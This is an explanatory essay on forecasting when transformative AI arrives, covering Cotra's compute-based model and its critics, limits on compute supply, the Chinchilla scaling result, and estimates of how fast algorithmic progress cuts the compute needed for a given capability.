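Much of the argument over Cotra's forecast was about where the bulk of the distribution should lie. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, proposed a way to settle it in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude). He imagined that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that DeepMind and OpenAI could use 10³⁵ FLOP on their largest models instead of the roughly 10²³ they really used. He asked what they could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had.

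He described five projects. In one, DeepMind trains a game-playing network the size of a human brain on all 30,000 games in the Steam library, which takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. In another, researchers simulate brains neuron by neuron. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so they can run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, adjusting the design between generations. In a third, researchers breed intelligent creatures in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the researchers would have to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo thought they might manage this by selecting directly for intelligence and starting with large-brained animals. He put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%.

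Cotra's model uses the answer directly, as the probability that the requirement with 2020 methods is at most 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP, which amounts to an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that an answer of 80% should move the median arrival date about ten years earlier, from 2050 to around 2040. At the growth rates in Cotra's best guess, cutting the requirement by three to four orders of magnitude would also bring the date forward by ten years. At the recent growth rate, the same cut would bring it forward by less than four years.

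One reader pointed out that starting from a compute budget helps people notice approaches that need less compute, whereas estimating the requirements of a particular imagined machine assumes that the machine is a sensible use of compute. But the answer still depends on how impressive the imagined projects seem, and Kokotajlo offered them as an aid to intuition. He took some confidence from there being five, though they could all fail for the same reason, for instance if none of them gives the AI the right things to practise.

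#### Uncertainty about growth

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objected to Cotra's use of a single guess for each growth rate. He thought that adding the missing uncertainty would make the forecast so wide that it would barely narrow his earlier view that AI was "very roughly 10 to 100 years away".

Uncertainty about the growth rate moves the late dates more than the early ones, because the gap is divided by that rate. Ignoring the spending cap, the gap of 7.9 orders of magnitude closes in 19 years at 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. Halving the growth rate lengthens that to 37 years, while doubling it shortens it to nine. But one reply to Barnett noted that the uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, so accepting the criticism ought to raise the probability of AGI by 2030.

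Barnett also expected the date to be later, mainly because of hardware. Based on the slower recent trend in prices, he gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In the same reply, he suggested that chips specialised for AI would beat the general trend for a while. They have done so. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. That is faster than Cotra assumed, but performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

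Marius Hobbhahn, who also criticized single guesses, re-ran Cotra's model in 2022 with inputs he found more plausible. He assumed that the AI would be about a third the size of the brain instead of ten times its size, and that the compute requirement would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors and assumed that chip prices would fall slightly more slowly.

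| Chance of affordable compute | Cotra's best guess | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2025 |
| 50% | 2052 | 2036 |
| 75% | 2085 | 2052 |

The smaller model accounts for half the shift in the median. It lowers the training requirement of the neural-network anchors by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, which is worth seven or eight years at Cotra's growth rates. Most of the rest presumably comes from faster algorithmic progress, which would also help explain why the late dates moved so much more than the early ones. Astral Codex Ten credits Hobbhahn with guessing correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought. He also ran an aggressive version with a median of 2032, and by the end of 2023 he considered even that too late.

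### What forecasters expected developers to spend

Two groups had forecast spending, which is easier to check than the compute requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Some of the tournament's questions closely matched inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model.

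| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of affordable compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | about 2050 | about 2090 |

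Spending growth accounts for more of the 40-year difference than any other input. Many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting back. Cotra instead started from what a company could afford and how much a transformative model would be worth to it. At the superforecasters' rates, effective compute grows by 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold saving would make the forecast 3.4 years earlier.

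The superforecasters probably wouldn't have endorsed the date of 2090, because they didn't accept the rest of the model. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave 3.75%, though that question defined transformative AI by a jump in world economic growth.

The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, the year of the tournament, which was already more than they forecast for the end of 2024. Cotra's template was much more accurate. Its inputs imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. The superforecasters' inputs imply about a twentieth of that for 2024.

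Cotra's figure was close partly by luck. In 2022 she decided that compute was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed, because big companies get discounts and newer chips were better. At the revised price, $1 billion would have bought almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above any known training run. She also said that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before. Even so, Astral Codex Ten finds that her estimates of yearly growth in spending and in compute per dollar were fairly close, and converting savings into years depends on growth, not on the starting level.

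### How long supply can keep growing

Cotra expected growth in spending to slow sharply after 2025, with spending doubling every two years at the fastest. If the cost of the largest run instead keeps rising 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion, it reaches her cap of 1% of American GDP around 2030 rather than 2042. Growth this fast makes each tenfold saving worth fewer years, but it also means spending reaches the cap and slows down sooner.

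The companies training the largest models have so far been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier, which is about fourfold growth a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year, so they could expand by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and increase their share by a third each year have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

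Money is likely to be the constraint then. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Once the leading companies have run out of room to expand, fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, since even flat investment would keep adding chips to the stock for years.

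Chips are already scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. In the longer run, chip factories may become too expensive to build. A reader of Barnett's post who works in the industry noted that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25 years. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Others replied that the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady because each new factory also produces far more, but companies still have to pay for a whole factory.

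Power and construction limit how quickly money turns into compute. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of the largest initial training runs to construction delays, a shortage of chips, and researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

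Developers have also gotten more compute out of the same chips by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

A slowdown in compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this by treating experiments as the only input to better algorithms. In the model, algorithms improve in the long run at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If all research compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast, and so METR's time horizon, the length of task an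 AI model completes with 50% reliability, also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the paper projects that AI models will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is extrapolated. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The evidence for the model is suggestive but limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link from compute to capability but doesn't test whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows. The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute. Growth in the time horizon has since accelerated, from doubling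 every seven months to doubling about every 3.6 months by METR's November 2026 estimate, although Epoch AI's figures show no matching acceleration in compute.

In a slowdown, the effect of a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for AGI depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. Suppose budgets for the largest runs stopped growing, so that compute grew only through better chips, at the recent 49% a year. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, the reduction would bring AGI forward by about a year and a half. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it would bring AGI forward by about three years.

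## Why the Chinchilla result was read as both shortening and lengthening forecasts

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. With a better balance, the same compute produced a more capable model. Some people took this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, while Cotra counted it as a reason to expect transformative AI later. They differed because the first group held fixed how capable the AI has to be, while Cotra held fixed how many parameters it has to have.

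### The advice of 2020

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against training data, because doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues ran experiments with up to 23 billion tokens of text and found that the loss fell as a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute cut it by the same proportion, about 11% if the developer used the compute well. They also found that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so they advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger and to stop training well before the loss levelled off. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times as much compute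 should use about 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much data.

The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. Microsoft and Nvidia gave Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but trained it on slightly fewer tokens.

### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The losses for each budget form a valley when plotted against model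 size, and the best size is at the bottom.

They also fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "tomorrow is" can be followed by "Monday" or "Tuesday". The next term is the penalty for limited parameters, and the last is the penalty for limited training text. If a developer uses the whole compute budget to make the model larger, the parameter penalty shrinks but the text penalty stays large.

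All three methods led to nearly the same recommendation, which was to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. The difference from the earlier recommendation grows with the compute budget. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' exponents imply 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the data, whereas equal scaling implies 32 times as much of each.

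Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the rate finishes falling at about the point where the training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved. This made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it is. The error mattered most at small budgets, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues also used mostly smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had over 500 million.

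To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result, would be 63.4%. Chinchilla was also cheaper to use because, with a quarter of the parameters, it does about a quarter of the computation for each token.

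The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher rests on only two training runs, which differed in more than size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of text. Chinchilla's training data was also four times as large, so it was more likely to include some test material. Still, the team had predicted the result from much smaller models before training Chinchilla, which is stronger evidence than an explanation made up afterwards.

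The formula contained a mistake. As first published, it implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula.

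| | Original fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. This also explained its suspiciously narrow error bars, since error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the main finding, but it also implies that following the finding saves less compute than the original fit suggested.

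Training on twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run for millions of users.

### Holding capability fixed

Rohin Shah gave both readings of the result in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* of July 2022. Developers could get noticeably better capabilities from the same compute, so he thought the result clearly shortened forecasts that extrapolate from current progress, unless the forecaster had expected an even bigger improvement.

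Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, estimated the saving from training a smaller model on more data, using Google's language model PaLM as an example. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and Nardo assumes it was trained on 585 billion tokens. DeepMind's original formula gives it a loss of 1.94. By the same formula, a model with 45 billion parameters trained on 1.75 trillion tokens would reach that loss with 25% of the compute. Nardo estimated that training PaLM cost $12 million, of which Google wasted $9 million.

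Epoch AI's corrected coefficients reduce the estimated compute saving from three quarters to about half. With these coefficients, the model that matches PaLM's loss using the least training compute has about 94 billion parameters and is trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The original fit gave too high an estimate of the compute Google wasted by training PaLM on too little text.

Each figure is for a model that already existed, but a forecaster needs the saving at the scale of future models. If developers had kept following the 2020 advice, their models would have become increasingly unbalanced. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 1.6 times less compute. At a thousand times GPT-3's compute, close to the scale of Grok 4, the saving would have been tenfold. So for a forecaster who expected developers to keep following that advice, the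 DeepMind result also raised the growth rate of effective compute.

Developers weren't following the 2020 advice exactly, though. Nardo found that, in 45 language models published between 2018 and 2022, parameter counts tripled each year while data grew 2.3-fold. At the same rate of compute growth, that advice would have meant growing parameters fourfold and data 1.7-fold a year. Extending the actual trend to a thousand times GPT-3's compute gives a saving of about 2.4-fold, not tenfold. All of these figures depend on extrapolating a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters and on treating equal loss as equal capability.

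### Holding size fixed

Shah thought the implication for Cotra's framework was more complicated, because Cotra fixes the model's size before estimating how much data it needs. If a model of a given size needs more data than she assumed, training it takes more compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, is compute-optimal only when trained with about 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 3.7 trillion tokens. That is about 12 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Someone who believed that AGI required exactly 175 billion parameters and compute-optimal training would have concluded from the paper that AGI needed about 12 times as much compute as they had thought.

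Cotra gave this argument in her 2022 reassessment, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. In her 2020 report, the required data grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but the Chinchilla result implied that it should grow in direct proportion. Her other reasons for revising the forecast mostly favored an earlier date, and she thought them much stronger, so her overall forecast still moved earlier.

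The change in the exponent raises the requirement about fivefold for a model with Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is 3,000 times as many parameters as a model with 10¹¹, roughly the size of models that developers had trained by then. Scaling up by that factor requires 3,000 times as much data under the new rule, compared with about 600 times as much (3,000 to the power 0.8) under the old one.

This assumes that the two rules agree at 10¹¹ parameters, but they differ slightly there. With the constants in Cotra's report, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter. Twenty per parameter would be about nine times as many.

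The increase would have been far larger if Cotra had used Kaplan and colleagues' compute-optimal advice in 2020. Under that advice, data grows only as parameters to the power 0.37, and extrapolating from GPT-3 gives about 5 trillion tokens for a brain-sized model, less than a thousandth of what the 20-token rule requires. Cotra's exponent is closer to the 0.74 that Kaplan and colleagues found was needed to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Her forecast already gave large models much more data than developers gave them at the time.

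Nardo points out that a forecaster could just as well fix the amount of data required, for instance by assuming that AI becomes transformative once it has trained on as much data as human evolution supplied. Nardo puts this at about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, counting 100,000 words a day for two million years. On the trends in Nardo's dataset, models would have reached that amount in about 2030 and Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at almost the same time. If developers switch to following DeepMind's advice and compute keeps growing at the same rate, models reach the data target earlier, in 2027, and the parameter target later, in 2033. These aren't serious forecasts, partly because they ignore how much text exists.

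### What each reading is worth in years

The table converts these changes into years using Cotra's best-guess growth rates for the period before spending reaches its cap and, separately, the recent rate that Astral Codex Ten reports.

| What the forecaster holds fixed | Compute requirement | At Cotra's growth rates | At the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, new exponent only | 5 times higher | 1.8–2.1 years later | 8 months later |
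| Brain-sized model, 20 tokens per parameter | 9 times higher | 2.5–3.0 years later | 11 months later |
| PaLM's loss, original formula | 4 times lower | 1.5–1.8 years earlier | 7 months earlier |
| PaLM's loss, corrected formula | 2 times lower | 9–11 months earlier | 3 months earlier |

Each row changes only one input to the forecast. The higher requirements apply only to Cotra's three neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the data formula, so her overall median would move by less than the table suggests. The formula also counts data points, which may each last hours or years in a long-horizon task, and nobody had tested whether a rule derived from next-word prediction applies to them.

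The dispute attracted a lot of attention for something worth three years at most, far less than the choice of horizon length.

### Can a cheaper method make AGI later?

One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Cotra posted the update, asked how finding a better way to train models could push AGI back, since developers could still use the old way. Another reader answered that it depends on the target. Someone who thinks AGI requires reaching a particular loss should expect it sooner, but someone who assumes that the brain has about the right amount of training for its size should expect it later. The commenter understood this but rejected the assumption, because biology tightly limits both the size of a brain and the experience it can get. The commenter thought Cotra was relying too much on the biological anchors if they could outweigh the fact that scaling had become more efficient.

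The commenter is right about new methods. The compute requirement is the amount used by the most compute-efficient method that works, so a new method can lower it but can't raise it.

A forecaster's estimate of the minimum compute needed for AGI can still rise when a more efficient method is discovered, because the same experiments may show that the old method needs more compute than the forecaster thought. Suppose a forecaster believes that the known method reaches AGI at 10³⁰ FLOP. New experiments show that it would really take 10³¹ FLOP, and also reveal a method that needs only a fifth as much. The estimate then doubles to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

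It isn't clear that the Chinchilla result raised the compute requirement for AGI. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the loss of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and showed that a developer could get a lower loss with the same compute by training a smaller model on more data. They did not show that a brain-sized model trained on Cotra's original amount of data would fail to be transformative. A forecaster gets a higher requirement only by also assuming that a brain-sized model needs its compute-optimal amount of data to match a brain. Cotra had some reason to assume this. She could base the model's size on the brain, but not how thoroughly to train it, so she relied on scaling research for that.

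Nardo considered a more direct way in which the old estimates might have been too low. For most combinations of size and data, DeepMind's formula predicts a higher loss than the 2020 formula, so a forecaster might conclude that reaching a particular loss takes more compute than previously estimated. Nardo drew no conclusion from this, because the older formula lets the loss fall to zero, which is impossible for real text. The two teams also measured loss on different text, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants depend on how text is split into tokens. For these reasons, the comparison is weak evidence about whether AGI became harder to reach.

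### Are brains undertrained?

Shah asked whether the result should lead forecasters to expect AGI to need a smaller model, and didn't think it was obvious that it should. Other readers thought it should, because the human brain looks badly undertrained by DeepMind's standard. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so at 20 tokens per synapse it would need at least 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, but a person who takes in 100,000 words a day for 50 years gets only about 4 billion.

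A comment on Cotra's update, which credits the idea to Shah, explains why evolution might produce such a brain. For a developer, doubling the data adds as much training compute as doubling the parameters. To double its data, an animal would have to live twice as long or its neurons would have to take in information twice as fast, and neither is easy. A longer childhood also makes it more likely to die before it reproduces. Extra neurons may therefore have evolved to make up for a lack of experience. If so, a developer with plenty of data could match human performance with a much smaller model.

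Taken literally, the argument more than cancels the increase in Cotra's requirement. One commenter estimates that the senses take in about 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 30. At 20 bits per token, that is roughly 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or half a token per synapse. If the brain obeyed Epoch AI's corrected formula and all of this input counted as training data, not just words, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss as the brain with about 12 trillion parameters and 170 trillion tokens. Training it would take about a hundredth of the compute needed to train a model with 10¹⁴ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. At Cotra's growth rates, that would bring the date forward by five or six years.

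The argument's weak point is that the brain probably doesn't follow a formula fitted to language models. People become fluent on a few billion words, and no language model of the time could do that. If the brain learns in a better way, we can't use the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to work out how much experience it should have had. One commenter noted that people choose what to study next, whereas the DeepMind models trained on whatever text they were given. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern proposes that the brain's apparent excess of connections lets it generalise from so little data. On that view, shrinking the model would remove this ability.

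Another commenter argued that a small model trained for longer could match a large one on familiar tasks but would still learn new ones more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer tokens is consistent with this. If AGI has to learn unfamiliar work as quickly as people do, model size may matter more than the loss indicates.

People also disagreed about whether evolution counts as part of the brain's training. If it does, brains have had an enormous amount of data and are small for that amount, which reverses the conclusion. The usual reply is that the genome is far too small to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. That seems right about detailed knowledge, but a short genome could still encode a very good way of learning.

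The undertrained-brain argument is a good reason to doubt that the brain's size is right for a machine. How much smaller the machine could be depends on how the brain learns, which experiments on language models don't show.

### Untied shoelaces

Another reason Nardo expected AGI sooner was that the result made further discoveries more likely. On the 2020 account, models were short of parameters. The brain has far more parameters than any model of the time, so it was no evidence that a machine could manage with fewer. On DeepMind's account, models were short of data. People learn from much less, so there was a more efficient way of learning for researchers to find.

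Felix Hofstätter, commenting on Nardo's report, thought this could just as well delay AGI, because progress would depend on researchers having new ideas, which are harder to count on than growth in compute. Nardo answered with an analogy. Your friend reaches the halfway point of a marathon in an hour and a half, and you guess that she'll finish in four hours. If you then hear that she has been running with her shoelaces untied, you should expect a faster finish, because her time so far is more impressive than you thought and she may stop to tie them.

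A commenter called Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, while nobody knew how to make language models learn from as little data as people do, and research can stall for years for lack of an insight. Matt Goldenberg objected that a large improvement can be found only once. Finding it shows that such improvements exist but also leaves one fewer to find. Which of these matters more depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

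Both objections are fair, and Paradiddle's identifies a flaw in the analogy. Language models had two handicaps in 2022. They had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, which DeepMind had already shown how to fix. They also needed vastly more text than a person does, and there was no known fix for that. Nardo's argument depends on the second handicap, but the shoelaces are a good comparison only for the first. Nardo seems to have had doubts too, and listed this as the least certain of the report's eight implications.

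Nardo added a qualification that helps explain why Cotra reaches the opposite conclusion from Shah's extrapolating forecaster. If you didn't know your friend's halfway time, hearing about her shoelaces should make you expect a slower finish. Someone who extrapolates from existing models does know the halfway time, because they have seen what Gopher can do, and they now learn that it did so despite badly balanced training. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her method had relied more on estimates of the brain's computation than on how impressive current models were. Her method therefore lacked a halfway time, so learning that models need more data could only raise its estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-sized model.

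## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The Chinchilla result was one of many improvements in method, and a forecaster needs the rate at which all of them together lower the compute requirement. Researchers have measured that rate several times since Cotra's forecast, with widely different results. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Two sets of experiments point to rates of about twofold a year or less.

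### Holding performance fixed

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a level of performance, find the least training compute that reached it in each year, and fit a line to the logarithm of that compute against time. The slope gives a halving time. Compute that halves every T months falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which is about 1.7 for a halving time of 16 months and 2.8 for one of 8 months.

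Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five highest-ranked labels included the right one for 79.1% of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained each later network until it matched that score, then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations in each pass. Cotra relied on this 44-fold saving, which is equivalent to a halving about every 16 months.

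Small choices affected the result. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Other tasks gave very different rates. In machine translation, the compute needed halved every six months. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

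Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold was probably too low, because their method measures progress only after someone has reached the chosen level of performance and so leaves out the advances that made reaching it possible. They guessed that scaling up a 2013 game-playing program to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. If they are right, the compute needed for a capability falls fastest before anyone has achieved it, and no one has yet achieved AGI.

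Cotra made the opposite adjustment. She argued that image recognition was an unusually easy target for researchers to optimise. She also thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement, so halving the compute needed for one would not halve the total. She relied too on Paul Christiano's reading of an older survey of six areas of computing, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. Her own halving times amount to a 1.2- to 1.4-fold improvement a year. She expected some readers to think the adjustment should go the other way.

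### Estimates from language models

Few developers retrain old models, so later researchers mostly worked from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on the same collections of text. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and made each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

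loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The fitted model omits the constant E because the data were insufficient to estimate it. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(a+b). In the best fit, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The widely quoted figure of threefold a year comes from this estimate.

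The same rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not show even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody had trained an old design at modern scale.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the quality of developers' methods affects how much compute they choose to use. If developers with better methods train larger models, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if those developers use their better methods to get by with less compute. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, wrote for Epoch AI in 2026 that the objection was potentially devastating, because the true rate of progress could be as much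 as nine times slower.

Predicting text slightly better doesn't always make a model more useful, so newer studies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models outgrow most benchmarks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that

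capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with the natural log of compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The slope was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained each generation with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

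That figure depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The rate is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) traced how the least compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The fastest fall is measured from xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute, and it is implausible that methods improved that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves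 the median unchanged.

The table converts these results to yearly rates and adds *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results.

| Estimate | Performance measure | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
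| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64, recalculated with newer data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, for which developers publish hardly any compute figures. Ho gets a slower rate, two- to fivefold a year, by comparing two models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam questions.

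### Catching up is cheaper than going first

Scher measured how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. These developers know the capability is possible, may know roughly how it was achieved, and can use the earlier model as a teacher. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

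The first developer to build AGI will have no existing AGI to learn from, so a forecaster who uses a catch-up rate to predict when AGI will first be built will put the date too early. The 2025 Rosetta Stone study dropped the models known to be distilled from other models, though developers often don't say which ones are. Scher kept them, which makes sense for a government that wants to know how soon others could copy a dangerous model.

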